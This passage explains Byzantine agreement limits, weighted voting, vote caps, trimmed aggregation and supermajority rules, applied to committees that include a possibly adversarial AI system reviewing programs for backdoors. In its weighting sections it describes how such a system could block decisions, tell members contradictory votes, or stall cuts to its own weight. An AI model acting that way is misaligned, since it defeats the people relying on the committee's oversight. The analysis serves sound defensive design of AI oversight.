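2. The chair is faulty and tells Ann to approve and Bob to reject. Bob honestly tells Ann that the chair said "reject". Ann has received exactly the same messages as in case 1, so she approves here too.
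3. The chair is honest and tells both to reject. Ann is faulty and tells Bob that the chair said "approve". Validity requires Bob to reject.

Bob receives the same messages in cases 2 and 3, so he rejects in both. Ann and Bob are both honest in case 2, but Ann approves and Bob rejects, which violates agreement.

Asking more questions does not help, because the liar can keep answering as an honest member would if it had received the other instruction. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues covers any number of message rounds.

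The limit for larger groups follows from the limit for three. Suppose some procedure let nine members cope with three faults. Three people could then each play the parts of three members. One liar among the people would amount to three faulty members, which the procedure can handle, so the three people could cope with one liar after all. Since they cannot, the procedure does not exist. The same argument rules out every group with n ≤ 3f, so without signatures a group needs

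$$n > 3f$$

The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could use two widely separated times to mean "attack" and "retreat". That would solve the original problem, which is impossible in this case.

### Why a fourth member is enough

With four members and one fault, two rounds of messages are enough to reach agreement. The chair sends an instruction to the other three members, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each then follows the majority of its three reports, one from the chair and two from colleagues.

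If the chair is honest, at most one of the other three is faulty, so each honest member has at least two true reports. If the chair is faulty, the other three are honest and relay its messages accurately, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result even if the chair sent them different messages.

To tolerate more faults, members also report what others told them about what others said, and so on for f + 1 rounds. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) credits Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong with proving that f + 1 rounds are necessary, even with signatures and reliable delivery. The number of messages grows quickly. For ten members to tolerate three faults, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues takes four rounds and 3,609 messages for a single broadcast, or about 36,000 messages if all ten broadcast a vote. Pease and colleagues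 meant their version only to show that a solution exists and left efficient ones to later work.

The limit counts members who may lie to everybody, and a group can sometimes tolerate additional members with lesser faults. *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (Wang, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues, 2015) studies members who send false messages to at most d others in each round. By its formula, a group of ten can tolerate three fully faulty members plus one that sends false messages to a single other member per round. If no member is fully faulty, the group can tolerate four of the milder kind.

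### What signatures change

The argument about Ann and Bob depends on Bob being able to misreport what the chair said. A digital signature prevents this because only its owner can produce it, and anyone can verify it and detect changes to the signed message.

Now the chair signs each instruction, and Ann and Bob show each other the signed copies. If the chair told Ann to approve and Bob to reject, both see two contradictory instructions signed by the chair. They then know the chair is faulty, and both follow a default fixed in advance, such as "reject".

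With more members, each one adds its own signature to any new instruction before passing it on. A faulty member might hold back an instruction until the last round and then show it to only one honest member. But by then it must carry f + 1 signatures, at least one of which belongs to an honest member who has already shown it to everyone. Broadcast with signatures therefore works for any number of faulty members if messages arrive on time.

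Signatures also help when some members cannot contact one another directly. The signed procedure then needs only a chain of honest members between any two honest members, whereas the unsigned one needs many separate routes so that true reports outnumber false ones.

Even when members agree on what the votes were, they can tolerate only a limited number of faults, because a signature proves who cast a vote but not whether the vote was honest. Suppose five of ten members report A and five report B, and all ten otherwise follow the procedure. Validity requires the group to choose A if the B voters are faulty and only pretending to prefer B, and to choose B if the A voters are faulty. The messages are identical in both cases, so no procedure can tolerate five faults among ten members. The group can tolerate four, because the six honest members can outvote the faulty ones once everyone has the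 same list of votes. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives the corresponding rule that 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faults if they use signatures.

### Messages that may arrive late

All of this assumes a known maximum message delay, so a member who hears nothing by the deadline knows that the sender is faulty. Without a maximum delay, members can't tell whether a silent member has crashed or is slow. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in the 1980s that in this case no deterministic procedure (one in which members make no random choices) can guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault is one member crashing.

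Random choices get around this. In a procedure by Gabriel Bracha, members repeatedly exchange votes, and those who see no clear lead toss a coin. Everyone can decide once enough coins match. The procedure tolerates any f below n/3, but large groups may wait a very long time. Huang and colleagues calculate that with ten members and three faults, each attempt has at least a one in 64 chance of success, and this lower bound halves with each additional honest member.

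Collective coin flipping could shorten the wait by giving everyone the same coin toss. In Huang and colleagues' method, members examine one another's past tosses and gradually ignore members whose tosses are too lopsided or too strongly correlated. This avoids the exponential wait but tolerates fewer than n/4 faults, or at most two among ten members. It works because faulty members have to interfere repeatedly to prevent a decision, whereas an adversary on a committee may need to cast only one wrong vote.

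The other way around the impossibility is to assume that delays eventually become bounded, however long they are at first. According to Wang and colleagues, deterministic procedures then work again, and the limit is still one third.

Signatures do not raise the limit when messages can be late. Suppose ten members try to tolerate four faults, and delays split the six honest members into two groups of three. The first group starts with A and the second with B. The four faulty members send signed votes for A to the first group and signed votes for B to the second. Each member of the first group sees seven votes for A and hears nothing from the other three members. Those three may have crashed and the seven voters may all be honest, so validity requires the group to choose A without waiting. By the same reasoning, the second group chooses B.

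With only three faults, this cannot happen to both groups. The smaller group of honest members sees at most six votes, so at least four members are silent. At least one of those four must be honest, so the group can safely wait for that member's vote.

The next table gives the largest number of faulty members that a group of ten can tolerate.

| Conditions | Broadcast | Agreement on votes |
|---|---|---|
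| Known maximum delay, no signatures | 3 | 3 |
| Known maximum delay, signatures | Any number | 4 |
| No maximum delay, random choices | 3, but a faulty sender may leave everyone waiting | 3 |
| No maximum delay, no random choices | 3, with the same drawback | 0 |

### Limits by weight

*Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) studies systems whose participants have unequal weights. Its main examples are blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep without a central authority. An attacker could register thousands of identities in an open blockchain, so many blockchains weight participants by the money or computing power they have committed rather than counting them equally. In systems with a manager, the weights can also depend on each participant's estimated chance of failing, which comes close to weighting by competence.

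With weighted votes, the fault limit is a share of total weight, usually one third. In a typical procedure, a decision needs support from members who hold more than two-thirds of the weight. Any two such groups have members in common who together hold more than one third of the weight. If faulty members hold less than one third, at least one honest member belongs to both groups and will not support contradictory decisions.

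With log-odds weights, a single member can easily exceed this limit. In a group with ten members of competence 0.6, an expert of competence 0.9 holds 35% of the weight, and one of competence 0.99 holds 53%. With equal votes, either expert would hold 9%.

| Weights in a group of eleven | Expert's share | Other members who may be faulty if the expert is honest | Other members who may be faulty if the expert is faulty |
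|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 9% | 3 | 2 |
| Log-odds, expert of competence 0.9 | 35% | 5 | No guarantee |
| Log-odds, expert of competence 0.99 | 53% | 7 | No guarantee |

If the group could be certain that the expert was not faulty, weighting would let it tolerate five or seven faults among the others instead of three. But if the expert is faulty, the guarantee fails even when everyone else is honest.

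The expert of competence 0.9, who holds 35% of the weight, can block every decision by staying silent, since a decision needs more than 66.7% and the other ten members hold only 65%. The expert can also cause two conflicting decisions by lying. If the other members split five to five between A and B, the expert can tell A's supporters that it votes for A and B's supporters that it votes for B. The expert and either group together hold 67.6% of the weight, so both decisions pass.

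This expert's weight falls within the limit if its competence is below about 0.884 or if the group has an eleventh ordinary member. For an expert of competence 0.99, the group would need at least 23 ordinary members. If messages arrive on time and carry signatures, the limit for agreement on votes is half the weight instead of a third. With ten ordinary members, an expert of competence 0.9 is within that limit, but one of competence 0.99 is not.

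Tonkikh and Freitas mention a common speculation that members with more weight are more committed to the system and less likely to attack it. This is plausible when weight represents money, because an attack may destroy what the attacker owns, but a misaligned AI system with a high competence score has no such stake.

Many procedures can be adapted to weighted members by replacing "two-thirds of members" with "two-thirds of the weight". This does not work for tools that need whole shares, such as those that split a secret key among members. For these, Tonkikh and Freitas convert large weights into small numbers of "tickets". For example, they can ensure that any set of members with less than a quarter of the weight gets less than a third of the tickets. A procedure that tolerates one third by number then tolerates one quarter by weight, and for many problems they avoid this reduction in tolerance.

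In that example, the 42,920 participants in the blockchain Algorand needed only 745 tickets between them, so more than 42,000 received none. Tonkikh and Freitas explain that many participants own very little of the total funds. Because of this inequality, a blockchain's number of participants is a poor guide to how many of them an attacker has to capture.

### Crashes and changes of weight

An honest member with a large weight can still cause trouble by failing. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (Heydari, Silvestre and Bessani, 2023) studies storage systems in which servers can crash but never send false information, and an operation needs servers with more than half of the total weight. Such a system survives any f crashes if its f heaviest servers together hold less than half of the total weight.

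With equal votes, the group of eleven survives any five crashes. With log-odds weights and an expert of competence 0.9, it survives any three crashes, because the expert and two others hold 48% of the weight. Losing the expert and three others stops the group, since they hold 55%. If the expert's competence is 0.99, the expert's crash alone stops the group.

Lowering a member's weight when it becomes unreliable requires the members to agree on the new weights, and Heydari and colleagues prove that this is as hard as agreeing on anything else. Suppose one server has weight 1.5 and three others have weight 5/6 each, a total of 4, and the system must always be able to survive one crash. The heavy server asks to gain 0.5, and each light server asks to lose 0.5. Any one of these changes is safe, but any two would give the heavy server exactly half the total, so only one request can succeed. If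 every server posts a proposal before making its request, they can all adopt the proposal of the server whose request succeeded. Any method for changing weights could therefore be used to reach agreement, which deterministic procedures cannot guarantee when delays have no limit and a server may crash.

Requiring one server to lose whatever weight another gains does not solve the problem, because the safety of a transfer depends on every server's weight. Servers can transfer money between accounts under the same conditions, since a payment is safe as long as the payer's balance stays above zero. Heydari and colleagues find a restricted version of weight transfer that works, mainly by keeping each weight within a limited range.

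Their concern was speed rather than trust, but the result also matters for groups that learn weights from past performance. Those methods assume that everyone uses the same table of weights, and keeping the table consistent requires a separate agreement procedure, along with time limits or random choices. If that procedure also needs two-thirds of the weight, the expert with 35% can block a reduction in its own weight by not responding.

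### A common decision can still be wrong

Agreement procedures force a faulty member to commit to one vote that everyone sees. It can no longer gain extra power by telling different members different things, but it can still vote for the wrong option.

Validity offers little protection against that. It applies only if all honest members start with the same opinion, and seven honest members of competence 0.6 do so about 3% of the time. Otherwise, it allows either result. Lamport and colleagues recommend a majority vote and note that a few traitors can change it only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a choice between two acceptable plans, but if the question is whether a program contains a backdoor, one decision is wrong however closely the honest members split.

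Suppose ten members, three of them adversaries, each broadcast a vote and then decide by simple majority, with a coin toss to settle ties. The group is within the limit of n > 3f, so the honest members always reach the same decision. If their competence is 0.6, that decision is correct 29% of the time, compared with 71% for the seven honest members alone. If their competence is 0.9, it is correct 91% of the time. The jury threshold still applies after agreement, so a large group with 30% adversaries needs honest members of competence above 0.71.

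Zheng and colleagues' experiments with language models could not have exceeded the one-third limit, because they measured how often answers were correct. The limit concerns whether honest members can guarantee a common decision whatever the others do.

### Members whose answers vary

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) claims that classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to groups of language models. It argues that the theory assumes deterministic and verifiable members, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It adds that bad behaviour may emerge gradually and that the number of compromised members can change.

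The theory allows for members that act at random. Faulty members may do anything, and the honest members in Bracha's procedure toss coins. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao that one third is still the exact limit for randomised procedures. These procedures work the same way however a member arrives at its vote, so a language model can supply the vote while ordinary software handles the messages. In the 2026 study *Can AI Agents Agree?*, by contrast, the models themselves exchanged proposals and tried to converge, and one Byzantine member was enough to make them fail.

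The classical fault limits also apply to gradual misbehaviour. Chu says that such misbehaviour defeats the fault detection on which classical methods rely, but Pease and colleagues note that their procedure need not reveal who is faulty. Chu also credits Jo and Park with proving that groups of language models need new methods of verification. Jo and Park's abstract describes a system and experiments but no such proof, and their system depends on classical assumptions, including a known maximum delay and an honest majority.

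*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that two correctly working AI systems may reason and act differently even when they have the same inputs and instructions. This undermines one classical technique, often used in reliable computers, of running the same calculation on several processors and treating any mismatch as a fault. The technique makes sense only if all working processors give the same output.

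Lee and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting random errors and invented facts as Byzantine faults. This keeps language models within the theory, but a group can then exceed the limit without any adversary. Among ten honest members of competence 0.6, more than three, the limit for a group of that size, are wrong 62% of the time. Even at competence 0.9, this happens 1.3% of the time. Treating every honest mistake as a possible attack also ignores that independent mistakes partly cancel.

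Chu's point about the changing number of compromised members is the most serious one. The theorems allow the number to change, and Huang and colleagues' adversary can take over members while the procedure is running. But the total must stay below the limit, and an agreement procedure does nothing to keep it there. Chu cites an experiment in which a single malicious image, passed from one AI system to another, compromised over a million of them. A group of eleven tolerates only three faults, so a flaw shared by five copies of one model would also exceed the limit.

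## Rules that limit how much one member can do

Agreement procedures ensure that all members count the same votes, but a member with a large weight can still use its vote to lead the group to a wrong decision. To prevent this, the group has to change the rule that turns votes into a decision. It can cap each member's weight, discard some votes on each side before combining the rest, or require more than a simple majority for a risky change.

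### Weight caps

Log-odds weights give the AI system in the example committee 11.3 votes, against ten for everyone else together. Suppose the committee caps the system at five votes. There are then fifteen votes in total, and eight win. If the system votes correctly, the correct option needs three of the other ten votes, which it gets 98.8% of the time. If the system votes wrongly, the correct option needs eight of the ten, which it gets 16.7% of the time. An honest system is right 99% of the time, so the committee's accuracy is

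$$0.99\times 0.988+0.01\times 0.167\approx 0.980$$

An adversarial system always votes wrongly, which leaves 16.7%. The next table gives the results for other caps. Its last two columns show how unlikely an adversarial system must be for the committee to gain by raising the cap from the value in the row above. The final column assumes that a wrong decision does ten times as much harm when the system is adversarial, because such a system can choose which decisions to spoil.

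| Votes for the system | Accuracy if honest | Accuracy if adversarial | Worth the step up if risk is below | Same, with tenfold harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 63.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 94.0% | 38.2% | 30% | 4% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 16.7% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 98.9% | 4.6% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 99.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

If the system is honest, the first two extra votes add almost eleven percentage points of accuracy and the last four add about a tenth of a point. The last four also remove the remaining protection. The break-even risk of about 20% calculated earlier compares only the top and bottom rows, and at that risk a cap of three votes does better than either.

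Discounting a member's weight for possible misalignment already caps it, since a member with a 10% chance of being adversarial can never get more than 5.4 votes. A fixed cap is useful in practice because it applies however the member gained its weight. Like the influence limiter, it limits the damage from a member's first betrayal, before there is any betrayal on record.

Caps also have a basis in statistics. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) studies how to choose between two hypotheses when the true probabilities may differ somewhat from the model's. The standard test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, as log-odds voting does with votes, so one extreme observation can outweigh all the others. Huber proved that a test that limits each observation's contribution has the best worst-case performance under two definitions of how far the model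 may be wrong.

### Caps in large groups

A large group loses very little accuracy by capping members' weights. A thousand members of competence 0.6 are almost always right even without help from AI systems. If each AI system counts for three votes instead of 11.3, an attacker needs about 67 of them, rather than 18, for an even chance of making the group wrong.

Even in large groups, a few members can gain very large weights if people may delegate their votes, as in liquid democracy. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) describes "super-voters" who amassed enormous weight in real systems while most participants received no delegations. It mentions caps as one remedy, but instead proposes spreading delegations to minimize the heaviest voter's weight.

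According to *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), when everyone is honest, delegation does no harm in large groups if the largest weight grows more slowly than the group and average competence does not fall. Limiting the largest weight helps because it limits how much the result can vary by chance. If votes are independent and no member holds more than a share s of the total weight, the weighted share of correct votes has a standard deviation of at most ½√s. With a limit of 1%, that is five percentage points, so a group whose weighted average competence is 0.6 has a margin of at least two standard deviations above 50%.

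*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, by Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, extends Condorcet's conclusion to weighted votes that need not be independent, if each member's "effect" is small. The effect is a weighted version of the correlation between a member's vote and the outcome. Capping weights alone does not guarantee small effects, because a leader with one vote has a large effect if half the group copies that vote.

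Capping members' weights does not reduce accuracy if the heavy members are no more competent than the rest. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) shows that equally competent voters are most accurate with equal weights, or with any weights under which no minority can outweigh a majority. *Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (2021) models malicious voters in a setting where voting takes effort, and finds that delegation gives better decisions than ordinary voting when such voters are few, but is risky otherwise. The paper suggests studying caps on delegated votes in further work.

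### Dropping votes on both sides

A cap works when the group knows which member has too much weight. If all members have equal weight and a few unidentified members are adversaries, the group can drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest, as in judged sports. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, asked when this is the best possible rule.

In their main model, n experts answer a yes-or-no question. The honest experts are equally competent, but their errors may be correlated in ways the group does not know. Up to k experts are adversaries, who know the right answer, see all the honest reports and collude. The rule turns the reports into a probability that the answer is yes, and its loss is the distance between that probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no).

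Comparing rules by their worst possible loss would be useless, because every rule does badly when the experts know nothing. Guo and Kong therefore use regret:

$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of the rule}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of an ideal aggregator}]$$

A rule's regret is how much worse it performs than an ideal aggregator that is given only the honest reports and their exact correlations. The best rule has the smallest regret under the worst combination of correlations and adversarial behaviour.

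If the share of adversaries is not too large, the best rule drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If eight of eleven experts say yes and k is two, the rule drops two yeses and two noes, leaving six yeses and one no, which average to a probability of 6/7. When the group needs a decision instead of a probability, the best rule drops the same reports and follows one of the rest at random. In this example, it would choose yes with probability 6/7.

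A group of eleven with two adversaries and nine honest members of competence 0.9 shows why no rule can do better. Suppose that when the answer is yes, all nine honest members say yes 87.1% of the time and only two say yes the other 12.9%. When the answer is no, none of them says yes 87.1% of the time and seven say yes the other 12.9%. Each honest member is right 90% of the time. The ideal aggregator can always identify the correct answer, because counts of nine and two honest yes votes occur only when the answer is yes, and counts of zero and seven only when it is no.

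The two adversaries remove this distinction by always giving the wrong answer. Whichever answer is correct, the group now sees either nine yeses and two noes or the reverse. The best it can do is follow the nine, which is wrong 12.9% of the time, and the trimmed rule has exactly this error rate.

If both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest members are equally good at recognising each, the regret with a share γ of adversaries is

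$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-p)}{1-2\gamma}$$

At competence p = 0.9, regret is 10% with no adversaries, 13.3% when they make up a fifth of the group, and 30% when they make up two-fifths. It reaches 50% when their share is 1 − 1/(2p), about 44% here, which is also the limit for simple majority among independent members. Beyond that share, the best rule ignores the reports. For a given share, the size of the group doesn't affect regret, because members whose errors are perfectly correlated are no more accurate together than one of them alone.

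### What trimming gains and loses

Simple majority is an extreme form of trimming. If eleven members' votes are put in order and five are dropped from each end, only the middle vote is left, and it agrees with the majority. The next table compares the two rules in the same group.

| Rule | Wrong if honest errors are independent | Wrong under the worst correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.8% | 22.5% |
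| Drop two on each side, follow one of the rest at random | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Follow any member at random | 26.4% | 26.4% |

Simple majority does worst when the honest members split five to four on 22.5% of questions and are unanimously right on the rest, because the two adversaries can then reverse every close vote. The trimmed rule limits that damage, but it follows a mistaken member one time in eight even when errors are independent and the majority is almost never wrong. It suits a group that knows nothing about how its members' errors are related.

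The group also has to guess k, and guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. If the same group prepares for one adversary when there are two, its worst-case error rises from 12.9% to 21.1%, while preparing for three raises it only to 15.0%. Guo and Kong report that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the guess, though their printed formula has a reversed sign, since it would give plain averaging a negative regret here.

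If the loss is the squared distance from the truth, the best rule also becomes more cautious. In this group, it never gives a probability below 12.9% or above 87.1%, however one-sided the reports are. Choosing those limits requires knowing the members' competence and the prior odds. A group that knows neither can do no better in the worst case than always answering 50%.

Trimming helps only because some members are adversarial. In a related problem where every expert honestly reports an expected value, *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) proves that a plain average has the smallest worst-case regret.

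Guo and Kong tested their rules on image recognition. They trained 100 classifiers, each on a random 20,000 of 50,000 images, to identify whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. They then added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Under squared loss, their cautious rule did best and simple majority came close. Plain averaging did well with few adversaries and much worse with many. When they scored decisions instead of probabilities, the random trimmed rule and simple majority were both right about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a model trained on all the images.

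For yes-or-no decisions, the experiment gives no reason to prefer trimming to simple majority. The classifiers were accurate enough for simple majority to stay accurate even with many adversaries. If the test images were spread evenly over the ten classes, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, so the 96% is less impressive than it looks. When the adversaries were few and answered at random, plain averaging beat the cautious rule, which Guo and Kong call "overly conservative" in that case.

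### When one adversary is enough

The theorem assumes that experts are equally competent. Without that assumption, a single adversary can make the reports worthless. Guo and Kong consider experts who report probabilities, where one may know the answer for certain and the others know nothing. The informed expert reports 100%, the adversary 0%, and everyone else 50%. If the truth is the opposite, the informed expert and the adversary swap reports. The group sees the same set of numbers in both cases, so it can only answer 50%. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough to make the reports worthless, however many honest experts there are.

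The example committee is in a better position because it knows which member is supposed to be the expert.

The same fragility affects more complicated votes. Log-odds weighting is a maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the option that makes the observed votes most probable. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, point out that a single outlying vote can badly corrupt such rules. They study members who rank many options, with honest rankings scattered around the correct one, and design a rule that stays close to the correct ranking if fewer than 10% of the voters collude. This holds even if the colluders see all the honest rankings first, and the error they can cause doesn't grow with the number of options. However, with ten options and 5% colluders, the guarantee requires tens of thousands of votes, even before counting some further factors.

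### Requiring more than a simple majority

A supermajority requirement makes it harder to force a wrong change and easier to block a right one. If the example committee needs at least two-thirds of the votes to approve a program, and all members have equal votes, eight of the eleven must vote in favour.

When approval requires eight of eleven votes, an adversarial AI system that votes to approve an unsafe program needs at least seven of the ten other members to approve it by mistake. This happens 5.5% of the time. Under simple majority, the system needs only five, which happens 36.7% of the time. If the program is safe, the system votes against it, so approval requires at least eight of the other ten members. That many vote to approve 16.7% of the time, while at least six, enough for a simple majority, do so 63.3% of the time.

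| Rule | Safe program approved, honest system | Safe program approved, adversarial system | Unsafe program approved, honest system | Unsafe program approved, adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 83.2% | 63.3% | 16.8% | 36.7% |
| Two-thirds, equal votes | 38.0% | 16.7% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Two-thirds, system has five votes | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 36.7% |

With equal votes, the two-thirds rule rejects most safe programs even when every member is honest, because the ten ordinary members are right less than two-thirds of the time. Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proves that a large group almost surely gives the correct option the required share of votes if average competence is above that share, and almost surely fails to if it is below. If average competence is only slightly above the required share, the group has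 to be very large. Fey calculates that among 100 members of competence 0.673, the correct option gets two-thirds of the votes only 57.5% of the time. If the ten ordinary members had competence 0.8, the committee would approve 87.7% of safe programs with an honest system and 67.8% with an adversarial one. The adversarial system could get an unsafe program approved less than 0.1% of the time.

The last row of the table combines a two-thirds rule with a cap of five votes. When the system is honest, the committee approves almost as many safe programs as under simple majority and makes far fewer dangerous mistakes. An adversarial system is no more likely to get an unsafe program approved, but it can block almost every safe one, so the combination makes sense only if delay does little harm.

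Suppose a share b of the members of a large group are adversaries, each of the other members votes correctly with probability p, and a change needs a share q of the votes. The adversaries can force a wrong change when b + (1−b)(1−p) > q and block a right one when (1−b)p < q. Raising q therefore makes wrong changes harder to force but right ones easier to block.

| Competence of honest members | Simple majority: adversaries needed to force or block | Two-thirds: needed to force a wrong change | Two-thirds: needed to block a right change |
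|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 44% | None |
| 0.8 | 38% | 58% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 63% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |

The two thresholds add up to 2 − 1/p for any required majority, as long as both are positive. At competence p = 0.8, the sum is 75%. A supermajority rule therefore shifts protection from good changes to the status quo without increasing the group's total tolerance.

Research on fake online voters, known as sybils, calls the two sides of this trade-off safety and liveness. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) defines a rule as safe if sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and as live if the genuine voters can change it against the will of the sybils. It reports that a group can preserve liveness with up to one-third sybils. A group of five with two sybils is past that limit. The sybils and one genuine voter have three votes together,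 so a safe rule must require at least four, but there are only three genuine voters. *Safe Voting* (2020) applies a stricter rule to the same group, requiring more than 90% of the votes. That rule is safe, but the genuine voters would need nineteen votes to pass anything the two sybils oppose.

### How large a majority to require

If members make only honest mistakes, a group should require a minimum lead in votes rather than a minimum share. When members are equally competent, each vote changes the odds by the same factor, so opposing votes cancel and only the lead counts as evidence. For example, if each member is right with probability 0.6, votes of 8–3 and 53–48 both favor the majority's choice by odds of 7.6 to 1, because both have a lead of five.

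In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) find that the best special majority depends on how strongly the group favours the status quo before the vote, how able its members are, and how many there are. If the status quo is initially nine times as likely to be right as the alternative, and each member has a 0.6 probability of being right, the group should adopt the alternative only if it leads by more than 5.4 votes. That requires at least nine votes in a group of 11, but only 54 in a group of 101.

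Requiring a fixed lead is unsafe if adversaries make up a fixed share of the group, because their number grows with the group. Ten adversaries among 101 members can turn an evenly split honest vote into a lead of about ten. The required lead therefore has to grow with the group, which is an argument for stating it as a share.

Supermajority rules also need a default for when no option reaches the threshold. List's *What is special about the proportion?* confirms that requiring more than a simple majority for a positive decision makes false positives less likely, but this helps only if false positives are the worse mistake. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) examines a symmetrical version, in which either option needs a special majority to win and the group otherwise makes no decision. Under a symmetrical two-thirds rule with equal votes, the example committee with an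 adversarial system is wrong 5.5% of the time, right 16.7% of the time, and undecided 77.8% of the time. With an honest system, it is still undecided 60.7% of the time.

Goodin and List prove that some such drawback is unavoidable, because no rule can do all three of the following: let a minority veto a decision, treat both options alike, and always decide unless the votes are exactly tied. Simple majority doesn't allow a minority veto, the ordinary supermajority rule doesn't treat the options alike, and the symmetrical supermajority rule often produces no decision. Indecision may be the least harmful of these drawbacks for a committee that can order further tests of a program, but it doesn't help a committee that must answer immediately.

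### The cost of discarding information

One objection to all these rules is that they discard some of what honest experts know. A cap leaves out part of a strong member's evidence, trimming removes correct votes along with false ones, and a supermajority rule overrides majorities that are probably right. If the AI system is the only member that can find a well-hidden backdoor, limiting its vote could cause the disaster the committee fears.

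The group can calculate this loss and compare it with the harm avoided. In the example committee, a cap of five votes lowers accuracy by about one percentage point if the system is honest and raises it by 16.7 points if it is adversarial. The cap is therefore worth having if the chance that the system is adversarial is above about 6%, or above 0.6% if wrong decisions do ten times as much harm in that case. Trimming compares less well. In the group with two adversaries and honest members of competence 0.9, it adds twelve points of error when honest members' errors are independent and saves fewer than ten under the worst correlation.

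This reply is strong only when the other members are reasonably competent, because a cap returns influence to them. If the ten ordinary members had competence 0.55 instead of 0.6, the same cap would lower the committee's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with an honest system, and the committee would be right only 10.0% of the time with an adversarial one. The cap would then improve expected accuracy only if the probability that the system is adversarial were above about 21%.

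Still, the calculation makes the disagreement specific. Someone who wants to give the system in the example committee eleven votes instead of five has to argue that the risk that it is adversarial is below about 6%, or lower still if its betrayals would be especially harmful. The argument has to rest on evidence other than the system's record.
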